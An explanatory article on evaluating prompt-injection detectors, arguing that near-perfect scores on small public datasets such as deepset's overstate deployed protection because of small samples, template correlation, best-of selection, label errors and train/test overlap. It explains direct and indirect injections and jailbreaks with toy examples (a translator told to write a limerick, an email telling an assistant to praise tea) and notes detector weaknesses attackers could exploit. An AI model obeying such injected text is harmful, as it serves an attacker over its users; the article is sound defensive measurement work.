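# Why near-perfect scores on small public attack datasets mislead about deployed defenses

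## What a detector is, and where a 99% score comes from

A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that labels text as an attack or as benign before a language model acts on it. Companies put these classifiers, also sold as guardrails, in front of chatbots, email assistants and similar applications because people can write text that makes a language model abandon the task its developer gave it. Detector developers commonly publish scores close to 99% on public collections of attacks.

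One of the earliest public detectors comes from deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework for language model applications. deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* reports 99.1% accuracy on a held-out test set, with one error. The company had collected 662 prompts, made up of 263 injections and 399 legitimate requests, and held back 116 of them for testing. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) ran the same detector on those 116 prompts. The detector flagged 59 of the 60 injections (98.3%) and none of the 56 legitimate prompts, so the 99.1% figure represents 115 correct labels out of 116.

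Other developers report similar scores. Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuned Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trained a different model on deepset's data and reached 99.13% on the same 116 prompts. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, used a random forest, a classical method, to label 40,086 texts from word frequencies alone, and about 99.5% of the labels were correct. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (October 2026) reported a detector that catches 99.4% of malicious inputs.

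### The attacks

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish the text it should obey from the text it should only read. A prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, suppose a developer sets up a model to translate users' messages into Spanish. If a user tells it to stop translating and write a limerick about cheese, and it does, the user has carried out a prompt injection.

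An injection is indirect when it arrives in data the model reads, such as an email or a tool's output. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to end every summary with praise for a brand of tea. The user never typed that line and may never see it. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the prompt as P = Combine(T, C, f(I)). The application rewords the user's instruction I as f(I), combines it with the external content C in a template T, and sends the resulting prompt P to the model, so anyone who can write into C can also write into P.

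A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. If a developer has barred a children's chatbot from swearing, and a child gets it to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate, the child has jailbroken it. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), by the security company HiddenLayer, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's goal. A jailbreak removes the restraints the model learned in training, while an injection makes a particular application serve the attacker's ends. The paper adds that people and datasets often mix the two up. A detection rate on a dataset that does so averages over two rather different problems.

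### Where the detector sits

A chatbot application sends each user message to the detector first, refuses the message if the detector flags it, and otherwise passes it to the model. deepset favors filtering at this point partly because the classifier is much smaller than the model and so costs less to run. Shaheer and colleagues propose a system that also warns users whose messages the classifier flags, locks them out for a while, and permanently bans them if most of their messages are flagged. With penalties like these, false alarms matter as much as missed attacks.

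An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mailbox or a web shop, and reads the results before it decides on its next step. *InjecAgent* (2024) is a set of test cases that Zhan and colleagues built for agents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) presents each case as a conversation: general instructions for using tools, a harmless request from the user, the model's call to a tool, and the tool's reply, which contains the attacker's instruction. Screening the user's request would miss the attack, because the request is harmless, so the detector has to screen every tool output before the model reads it.

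Most detectors classify text without its context. According to the Mozilla.ai documentation page *Deepset*, deepset's detector takes a user prompt or an untrusted snippet, without further context, and returns a label and a probability that the text is an injection. Such a classifier can't distinguish an ordinary request from an attack when the two use the same words and differ only in where they came from. *Prompt Injection Is a Geometry Problem*, a developer's undated personal page about a prototype detector, gives the example of a request to forward an email to the marketing department, which is ordinary when the user types it and an attack when it appears inside an incoming email.

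### The usual evaluation

Developers start with a labeled dataset, which they usually download from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, or assemble from several sources. Shaheer and colleagues took their attacks from HackAPrompt, a public contest in attacking language models, and their benign texts from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia articles. They removed duplicates, dropped very short inputs and kept equal numbers of attacks and benign texts.

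The developer then randomly splits the rows into a training set and a test set. Shaheer and colleagues trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the other 20%; other developers use 90% and 10%. Every row is equally likely to land in the test set, whatever its wording or source. In a variant called cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity and uses cross-validation in order to criticize it, got cross-validation scores on 18 merged datasets that were as close to perfect as anyone's.

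Developers commonly train a detector by adapting DeBERTa-v3-base, a small pretrained language model from Microsoft. Akhi describes a typical setup, in which the network condenses a text into a list of numbers h, and a final layer computes z = Wh + b, where z holds one number for "benign" and one for "malicious". Training adjusts the whole network, here over two passes through the data, so that the correct label tends to get the larger number. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

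To turn the probability into a decision, the developer chooses a threshold above which the detector flags a text. The default is 0.5, which amounts to picking whichever label, attack or benign, has the higher probability. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. Each threshold fixes an operating point, which is the rate at which the detector catches attacks together with the rate at which it flags benign text.

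Finally, the developer runs the detector on the test rows and reports the result, which depends on choices that a single published number doesn't show. Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy on the test set after each of 50 passes through the training data. It peaked at 99.14% within the first ten passes and was 98.27% throughout the last ten. The abstract gives the peak. The test set has 116 prompts, so the two figures differ by one prompt. The model card *deberta-v3-base-injection*, for a detector with the same accuracy as deepset's, lists 97.4%, 97.4% and 99.1% after three successive passes. The developer of the prototype mentioned above first measured 99.3%, then noticed that "cleaning" the test set had removed examples whose labels disagreed with the detector's own signal. With those examples restored, accuracy was about 95.5%.

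### What the metrics measure

All the usual metrics except AUC are calculated from four counts, together called a confusion matrix. These are the counts for deepset's detector on its 116 test prompts.

| | Flagged as an attack | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 60 injections | 59 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| 56 legitimate prompts | 0 false positives (FP) | 56 true negatives (TN) |

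| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all labels that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 115/116 = 99.1% |
| True-positive rate (TPR), recall or detection rate: share of attacks that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 59/60 = 98.3% |
| False-positive rate (FPR): share of benign inputs that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0/56 = 0% |
| Precision: share of flagged inputs that are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 59/59 = 100% |
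| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 99.2% |

Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the share of attacks in the test set. In a test set that Akhi built, 66% of the rows are attacks, so a rule that calls every input an attack gets an F1 of 79.5%. The TPR and FPR are less easily skewed by this share, because each is calculated from only one class.

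AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The deepset test set has 60 injections and 56 legitimate prompts, which make 60 × 56 = 3,360 pairs. The 59 flagged injections all scored above the threshold and the legitimate prompts all scored below it, so at least 59 × 56 = 3,304 pairs are in the right order. The other 56 pairs contain the missed injection and could be in either order, so the AUC is between 0.983 and 1. Because AUC measures only ranking, a detector with an AUC of exactly 1 can still miss attacks if its threshold is too high.

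Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated denominator, such as attempts, sessions or target behaviors. Some detector developers use the term more loosely. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* uses it for the share of malicious inputs that the detector failed to flag, whether or not any language model would have obeyed them, and reports 0.6% for its best detector.

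It helps to ask for the four counts themselves. Rahman and colleagues print a confusion matrix with 115 attacks and one legitimate prompt, which cannot be right for a test set with 60 injections and does not match their reported recall of 98.33%.

### The public datasets

Eight collections recur in this literature. The sizes below come from their makers where these have published them, and otherwise from HiddenLayer and Fomin.

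| Dataset | Size in rows | Share of attacks | Origin | Typical goal of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 662 | 40% | deepset, for training its own detector | Politically biased statements, overriding instructions |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | Qualifire, which also makes a detector | Jailbreaks through role-play, some injections |
| jayavibhav | about 327,000 | 50% | A Hugging Face account of that name | Hijacking instructions, jailbreaks |
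| safeguard | 8,236, plus 2,060 for testing | 30% | The Hugging Face account xTRam1 | Manipulating the context |
| BIPIA | 626,250 for training, 86,250 for testing | 95% to 99%, depending on the build | Researchers at Microsoft and two universities | Altered answers, advertising, scams, malicious code |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | Researchers, partly with GPT-4 | Harmful tool calls, theft of private data |
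| Mosscap | about 280,000 | No labels | A public contest run by Lakera | Extracting a password |
| HackAPrompt | 601,757 | No labels | A public contest in 2023 | One fixed phrase, or a hidden key |

Published descriptions of the same dataset do not always agree. For example, HiddenLayer says 37% of deepset's rows are attacks, which matches the 546 training rows but not the full set of 662.

The large prompt counts come from combining a much smaller set of instructions with other text. BIPIA has 250 malicious instructions, half for training and half for testing. One task's 202,500 training prompts combine 900 news articles, 75 instructions and three positions in the text (beginning, middle and end). *InjecAgent* pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, 30 that do direct harm and 32 that steal data, which makes 1,054 cases. Whoever generates BIPIA also chooses the share of attacks.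 Fomin's version has 15,000 rows, 95% of them attacks, while *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses a version with 175,000 attacks and 1,200 benign rows. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt-injection attacks, describes the injected sentences as plain commands.

Small datasets have more influence than their size justifies. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets* lists public collections for customers who want to test a commercial guardrail, including one with 79 prompts and another with 104. Sometimes a dataset's maker also makes the detector being tested. Qualifire's detector Sentinel, for example, scores 97.6% on Qualifire's benchmark, well above the other detectors that *CourtGuard* (2025) compares on it.

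HiddenLayer raises three objections to public datasets. First, they go stale. Developers train detectors on the known attacks and language model makers patch the weaknesses behind them, so the detection rate on the old list climbs while attackers have moved on. Second, the labels are unreliable, because many rows marked as attacks only ask for political or toxic content and use no attack technique. Third, too many of the datasets come from security contests, in which every participant pursues the same artificial goal. HiddenLayer advises against HackAPrompt and Mosscap, urges caution with deepset and jayavibhav, and recommends Qualifire's dataset.

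HiddenLayer sells a competing product and gains if customers distrust free benchmarks. Its article closes by recommending protective models and testing from companies like itself. Other sources nevertheless support two of its objections. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), who organized the contest, confirm in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that every challenge had the same goal, to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. They chose this goal because a program can check the result automatically and nobody has to elicit harmful text. Of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted, 83.2% succeeded, but only 7.7% of the 560,161 they tried in the contest's playground did, so a developer who labels the whole collection as attacks is mostly labeling prompts that failed. Shaheer and colleagues found simple greetings among the entries, so they filtered out inputs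 of ten tokens (words or word fragments) or fewer. Sources also disagree about Mosscap, where Fomin counts every row as malicious and HiddenLayer describes a mixture of malicious and benign text.

The evidence for staleness is weaker. HiddenLayer offers an explanation but doesn't compare old attacks with new ones. It sent samples of about 250 prompts from four datasets to three language models, which refused the HackAPrompt prompts less often than malicious prompts from better collections. The company takes this as a sign that the contest prompts are weak. But it concedes that a low refusal rate is ambiguous, because a model also doesn't refuse when a strong attack succeeds.

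Because single datasets are narrow, some developers merge several. In *Getting More Out of Prompt Injection Detection*, Evron describes how the security company Knostic tested two public detectors on 17 collections. ProtectAI's detector, advertised as 99.99% accurate, reached 90%, and deepset's, advertised as 99.14% accurate, reached 84%. Knostic then trained its own detector on the combined collections and reported about 99% accuracy, with a false positive rate of 0.002.

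### From the test set to a system in use

deepset does not maintain that its detector stops 99% of attacks. It calls the filter an additional layer of security, and it advises anyone whose legitimate prompts look different to replace the benign examples and train again. Readers who do take a score of 99% as the share of attacks that a deployed detector will stop have already swapped accuracy for the detection rate, which for deepset was 98.3%. Beyond that, they rely on five assumptions.

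1. The test set contains enough independent examples for its score to lie close to the detector's real performance. Among 60 injections, each one is worth 1.7 percentage points of the detection rate, and chance alone can move several of them.
2. The test examples are new to the detector. A copy, a light rewording or another product of the same template in the training data would let it succeed by recall.
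3. The detector responds to signs of an attack and not to signs of where a text came from. In the data of Shaheer and colleagues, all the attacks come from a contest and all the benign sentences from Wikipedia articles, so a classifier could get a perfect score by telling contest entries from encyclopedia prose.
4. Benign traffic resembles the benign half of the test set, and attacks are about as common in use as in the test. deepset's legitimate prompts are questions and keyword searches. An office assistant also has to process contracts, source code and emails in which colleagues tell each other what to do.
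5. Attackers do not respond to the detector. deepset did add some prompts that had fooled an early version of its own model, but a test set is a fixed list by the time anyone computes a score on it, whereas a person whose message a filter has blocked can reword it and try again.

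## How much a small test set can show

deepset's detector labeled 115 of 116 prompts correctly. If the company had collected another 116 prompts in the same way, the detector might have labeled all of them correctly, or only 112. The score is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, namely the share of all such prompts that the detector would get right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in any AI evaluation this way, as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions, and recommends publishing an error bar with every score. Few researchers do. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) covers three years of papers that report jailbreak success rates, and only about 5% of them test those rates statistically.

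### Intervals for deepset's 116 prompts

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook method takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of rows. It breaks down near 100%. deepset's detector caught 59 of 60 injections, and the formula puts its true detection rate between 95.1% and 101.6%. The detector also raised no false alarms on 56 legitimate prompts, and there the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if 56 prompts had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the method is unreliable even away from these extremes. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula rests.)

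The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit for deepset's detection rate is 91.1%, because a detector that catches 91.1% of injections would catch 59 or more out of 60 only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a result of 59 or fewer would be equally rare. The Wilson interval is an approximation with z = 1.96 and these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

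Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than they need to be. For deepset's results the two nearly agree.

| | Observed | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 115/116 = 99.1% | 95.3% to 99.98% | 95.3% to 99.8% |
| Detection rate | 59/60 = 98.3% | 91.1% to 99.96% | 91.1% to 99.7% |
| False-positive rate | 0/56 = 0% | 0% to 6.4% | 0% to 6.4% |

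So deepset's result is compatible with a detector that misses one injection in eleven.

Somewhat larger test sets help less than one might hope. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites a detector with 98.49% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on 465 records. That accuracy means seven errors, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 96.9% to 99.4%. The false-positive rate must come from only one or two false alarms.

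### The rule of three

A detector with error rate e makes no mistakes on n independent rows with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three: after no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

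A detector that labels all 116 of deepset's test prompts correctly could still have an error rate as high as 3/116, or about 2.6%. That figure combines missed attacks and false alarms. Only the 60 injections bear on the miss rate, which could be as high as 5%, and only the 56 legitimate prompts bear on the false-positive rate, which could be as high as 5.4%. (The table gives 6.4% because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% for each side.) A detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate prompts would have a 57% chance of raising no false alarms on deepset's 56.

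False-positive rates have to be very low where most inputs are benign, and it takes many examples to show that a rate is that low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many trials are needed in tests for harmful model outputs, and the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. Even a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 benign examples without a false alarm, so a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% should plan for many more than 3,000.

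### Rows from the same template

These calculations assume that the rows are independent, but rows made from one template usually aren't. A detector tends to flag either all of them or none, depending on whether it recognizes the template's fixed wording.

Let a test set contain n rows, with m rows per template, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two rows from the same template. If r is 0, the outcomes are unrelated; if r is 1, they always agree. Each row shares part of its luck with m − 1 others, so the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent rows. Dividing n by this factor, which statisticians call the design effect, gives the effective sample size:

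n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 rows, 50 from each of 20 templates, and r = 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the 1,000 rows carry as much information as about 25 independent ones. Generating more rows from the same templates adds almost no information, because one template can never carry more than 1/r independent rows would, here 1.25. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to language models that judge one item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

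If those 1,000 rows were independent, a perfect score would put the error rate below 0.3% by the rule of three. Kaur warns against using the effective sample size of 25 in the rule instead, which would give 12%, because it describes variance and isn't a count of trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own error rate. With r = 0.8, that model puts the upper bound at about 7%, more than twenty times the figure for independent rows.

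*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured an r of 0.74 for a small language model on grade-school math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. r was much lower, about 0.04, for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from. A detector's r could differ from both, so a developer has to estimate it from the detector's own results.

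Tests of detectors do reuse templates heavily. One test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) has 432 tool outputs with injections, all made from three attack templates. The outputs also differ in the attacker's goal and the surrounding text, so r may be well below 0.8. But even at r = 0.1, 432 such rows give only about as much information as 28 independent ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a test that puts each of 1,800 pairs of requests into ten of 65 injection wordings. Rows in that test can be related through the request or the wording, and the formula handles only one grouping at a time.

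deepset's test set has related rows as well. The company added translations of its prompts and kept each translation in the same split as its original. This prevents a translated training prompt from turning up in the test, but it also means that the 116 test prompts are not 116 independent ones. Miller measured the effect of translation on MGSM, a set of 250 math questions in ten languages, where the true standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That corresponds to an r of about 0.28.

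Miller's figures come from clustered standard errors. The method adds a term for related rows to the ordinary variance of the mean score. To compute this term, it multiplies the two rows' deviations from the overall mean for every pair of rows in a group, sums the products, and divides by n², where n is the total number of rows. If rows in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the error bar grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the error bar more than tripled. The *evalci* software library (2026) makes such calculations routine.

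Clustered standard errors, however, fail at the near-perfect scores that detectors tend to get. With a perfect score, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues show that clustered errors are also unreliable for lower scores when there are few groups. A common alternative is to resample whole groups many times and see how the score varies. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, does this with 90 cases, keeping all variants of a case together. Resampling can change a conclusion. *IDEA* (2026) reports a detector of hidden triggers in agents that operate graphical interfaces, with a false-positive rate of 0.6% to 0.8% against a target of 1%. When its developers resampled whole apps, the upper limit on that rate exceeded the target for three families of attacks, reaching 1.21% for one. But resampling needs enough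 groups. With only ten templates, Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating r from earlier data and using it to widen the interval raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

### Choosing the best score

Developers usually train several versions of a detector, with different models, random seeds or thresholds, and publish the best one. If they use the same test set to choose the best version and measure its score, the score is biased upward, because they chose it partly for its luck on those examples.

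Suppose each version of a model would label 97% of prompts correctly in the long run. A single version has a 13% chance of making at most one error on 116 prompts, which is a score of 99.1% or better. If a developer tries ten versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them scores that well is 76%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real chance is lower.

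If a developer picked the best of k versions, counting the discarded ones, a simple correction for a perfect score is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/k. For ten versions and 116 prompts, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 2.5% to 4.5%. The corrected bound holds however the versions' errors are related.

*Applying Pre-trained Multilingual BERT in Embeddings* (Rahman, Shahriar and colleagues, 2024) compares four classifiers on deepset's 116 test prompts and reports the best accuracy, 96.55%, in its abstract. The top two classifiers both had perfect precision and caught 56 and 55 of the 60 injections, so their ranking depends on one prompt.

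Choosing a threshold can involve the same mistake. If the injection that deepset's detector missed scored above every legitimate prompt, someone could lower the threshold until the detector caught it and report 100% on the same test, without changing the detector. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) partly avoid this in *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their own detector, by choosing thresholds on rows set aside from the training data. Across five rounds of cross-validation, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed within 0.2 percentage points. But when they match a competitor's false-positive rate, they choose the threshold on the same rows they score, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. It is cleaner to make every choice on a separate validation set and run the test once, but with only 662 prompts in deepset's dataset, that means giving up scarce training examples.

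### Wrong labels

A score measures agreement with the labels, and some labels are wrong. In a test set of 116 prompts, one wrong label would lower a perfect detector's score to 99.1%. deepset describes its detector's only error as an edge case, and nobody can tell whether the detector or the label was wrong without reading that prompt.

If 2% of the labels in a larger test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores 98%. A detector that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the wrong labels, which it can do if the same people or rules labeled its training data.

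Attacks are hard to label because intent is hard to see. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a contest in attacking an email assistant, reports that participants sometimes submitted harmless prompts to see how the defenses would react. The organizers labeled 104,583 submissions as injections and 9,452 as not injections, and marked 23,911, about one in six, as unclear. Dropping unclear rows makes a test's labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. Benign labels are no more reliable than attack labels. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, a language model paraphrased prompts from public collections, and each paraphrase kept the label of its original. The developers acknowledge that some rows may still be mislabeled. Goehausen and Sousa look for prompts that appear in several public datasets with conflicting labels, which no detector can get right in every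 dataset.

Labels sometimes affect a score more than the detector does. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) audits 300 responses from the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, 211 of them officially labeled positive. Using a keyword rule to count every response that followed the injected instruction raised the number of positives to 293. The lowest detector score in the comparison rose from 0.231 to 0.975. The corrected score still calls for caution because it depends on only seven negative examples.

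People who correct labels should do so without seeing the detector's output, because rechecking only the rows where its output disagrees with the label can raise its score but never lower it.

### What more rows cannot repair

A larger sample of independent rows narrows the interval around the detector's performance on inputs like those in the dataset, but gives no information about other inputs. Kaur describes a limiting case in which a system fails only on one kind of input, which is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of the traffic in use. The test can find no failures even though the system fails almost every time in use. Without some assumption that links the two sets of inputs, a test with no failures therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use. For the same reason, *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of defenses against social engineering, cautions against treating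 its intervals, which come from 20 families of constructed scenarios, as guarantees about deployment.

Munirathinam encountered this problem with a detector of changes in writing style within a document. The detector and a set of keyword rules together caught all 30 injections in a synthetic test and flagged none of the 50 benign documents. By the rule of three, the miss rate should have been at most 10%. Munirathinam then generated 50 new documents, 30 of them with reworded attacks. The style detector alone caught none of these attacks, and the system still missed eight (27%) with the keyword rules and a third detector added.

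Large public datasets have the same limitation. Fomin compared a classifier's accuracy on test rows from a dataset it had trained on with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The widest gap was 25.4 percentage points, on the jayavibhav dataset, which had 10,000 test rows. For that many independent rows, sampling error is at most about one point in either direction, which is too small to explain the gap.

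## Overlap between training and test data

A detector can label a test row correctly because its training data included that row or one much like it. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the detector during training. Leakage raises the test score without improving the detector's ability to recognize new attacks, and it may account for part of the gap that Fomin measured between familiar and left-out datasets.

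### Four kinds of overlap

| Kind of overlap | Invented example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same request appears in two rows | Compare the texts, or short hashes of them |
| Near-copy | One row repeats another with a typo corrected | Measure how many short runs of characters the texts share |
| Same template or generator | Two rows ask for a limerick, one about goats and one about lighthouses | Consult the dataset maker's records of how each row came about |
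| Repackaged dataset | A new collection includes an older one under another name | Compare the collections with each other |

For *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public prompt-injection datasets and removed 423,876 exact duplicates from the 868,374 records (48.8%). One dataset, TaskTracker, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 instructions. Each record holds only the attack instruction, so rows that place the same instruction in different documents count as duplicates. The merged data also contained 556 templates that occur in more than one dataset.

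Repackaging is harder to notice because the copied rows appear under a new name and often in a new format. The benchmark *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) draws on two collections, JailbreakChat and JailbreakHub. Its developers compared the first 150 characters of JailbreakHub's jailbreaks with the 76 prompts in JailbreakChat and treated a match as another instance of the same jailbreak. They removed 18 matches whose dates were inconsistent with those of the originals.

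Overlap varies by dataset and by how it is measured. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, counted the texts in each dataset that shared a run of 13 words with any other dataset of the same class. Narendra also counted close paraphrases by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, had few runs of words in common with the others, but about 15% of its texts had a close paraphrase elsewhere. About 10% of the texts in HarmBench, a similar collection, also had one. BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo (another benchmark for agents) had no overlap on either measure. However, comparing datasets with each other would not reveal the repetition inside BIPIA and InjecAgent, whose makers combined a small number of instructions with many texts and requests.

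### How a random split separates siblings

Suppose someone builds a dataset for testing a cooking assistant. They take the template "Set the recipe aside and write a limerick about ___", fill it with fifty topics, and label all fifty rows as attacks. A random 80/20 split puts about forty of these rows in the training set and about ten in the test set. A detector that has memorized the template's first nine words will catch all of the test rows, even if it has learned nothing else about attacks.

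Templates with only a few rows have the same problem. In a large dataset, let q be the share of rows that go to the test and m the number of rows made from one template. A test row from that template then has at least one sibling in training with probability

1 − q^(m−1)

With q = 0.2, this is 80% for a template with two rows, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. Five-fold cross-validation gives the same figures.

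### Splitting by group

Developers can avoid this by splitting the dataset by groups of similar rows.

1. Put each text into a standard form, for example lower case with single spaces, and break it into overlapping runs of five characters, called shingles. The word "limerick" gives "limer", "imeri", "meric" and "erick".
2. Estimate the Jaccard similarity of pairs of texts, which is the number of distinct shingles that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains.
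3. Link each pair whose similarity is 0.8 or higher.
4. Merge linked rows into groups. If row A links to row B and row B links to row C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C are less similar to each other.
5. Assign each whole group to one fold (one of the parts used in cross-validation), keeping the share of attacks about equal across folds.
6. Train and score the detector on ordinary folds, do the same on the grouped folds, and report the difference.

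In the limerick example, the rows about goats and newts share 44 shingles, and each has five of its own. Their similarity is 44/54, or 0.81, so the procedure links them. The row about lighthouses has eleven shingles of its own, so its similarity to the goats row is only 44/60, or 0.73, and the procedure does not link them. Shingles therefore find siblings reliably only when the fixed wording is long compared with the part that changes. If the dataset's maker has recorded which template produced each row, grouping by template is better.

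Comparing every pair directly is slow, since 10,000 rows make about 50 million pairs. MinHash is a shortcut. It uses a hash function to turn each shingle into an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their distinct shingles, so the probability that the two texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity, J. With k different hash functions, the share of minima that agree estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k), which is 0.035 for J = 0.8 and k = 128.

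Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It divides the k minima into b bands of r values each and compares two texts only if they agree on every value in at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 16 bands of eight values, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has a 6% chance.

When the training set is already fixed, a simpler remedy is to remove test items that are too similar to any training item. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, used locality-sensitive hashing to find and remove such items. It could not group sites by the kit that scammers had used to build them, because that information is usually unavailable. This method leaves the training data unchanged but makes the test set smaller.

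### The Gate AI harness

Goehausen and Sousa use grouped folds in their evaluation of Gate AI. They work for Constellation Network, the company that sells it, so this is a vendor's evaluation of its own product. Their data consist of 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks. They group exact copies, near-copies with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, and pieces of the same long prompt. They then define the leakage premium as

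ΔF1 = F1 on ordinary folds − F1 on grouped folds

An earlier version of the harness kept groups together but let the share of attacks vary between folds, which also affected F1. The current version balances that share across folds, so ΔF1 should reflect only leakage.

Goehausen and Sousa do not report a value for ΔF1. Neither does Constellation Network's announcement, *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), although it says the check would catch a detector that relies on near-duplicates. The headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the ordinary folds.

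Even a published ΔF1 near zero would need explanation. If the procedure finds no similar rows, every row is its own group, the grouped folds are another random split, and ΔF1 is close to zero by construction. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the check is uninformative in this case. Each prompt in their data fits into a single piece, so only copies and near-copies can form groups. Developers who report ΔF1 should therefore also report the number and sizes of the groups. A low value also can't rule out leakage through paraphrases, translations or encoded text, which share few shingles with the original. Goehausen and Sousa plan to add sentence embeddings for this reason.

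They also offer a random-label test as evidence against leakage. They shuffled the labels, compared the detector's existing predictions with them, and found an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. But predictions made before the shuffle will score close to chance however much leakage there was. Constellation Network describes a different version, in which it retrained the final classifier on shuffled labels. That version would also miss near-copies, because shuffling gives two copies of a prompt unrelated labels, so memorizing one no longer helps with the other.

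The company reports that F1 fell by 2.8 points, to 94.6%, when it tested the classifier on datasets it had left out of training. Leaving out a whole dataset keeps near-copies within it from being split between the training and test data, so the drop would include any inflation of the original score from such leakage, as well as the effect of unfamiliar data.

Grouped folds do not prevent overlap between the test data and the pretraining data of a detector's base model. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that deepset's dataset, safeguard and BIPIA appear in the pretraining data of modern foundation models. One way to avoid this overlap is to choose a base model whose training data ends before the benchmark's release.

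### How much overlap adds to a score

Few researchers have measured how far a prompt-attack detector's score falls when they remove the overlap. Akhi's experiments come closest. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combine one of 12 task templates, one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction that is either an attack or harmless. When Akhi trained a detector on a random 90% of the training pool and tested it on the rest, the detector labeled every row correctly. In that test, 70.1% of the held-back rows began with the same 50 characters as a training row. Accuracy dropped to 75.5% when Akhi tested on prompts with new documents, attack lines and harmless instructions, and kept three types of attack out of training.

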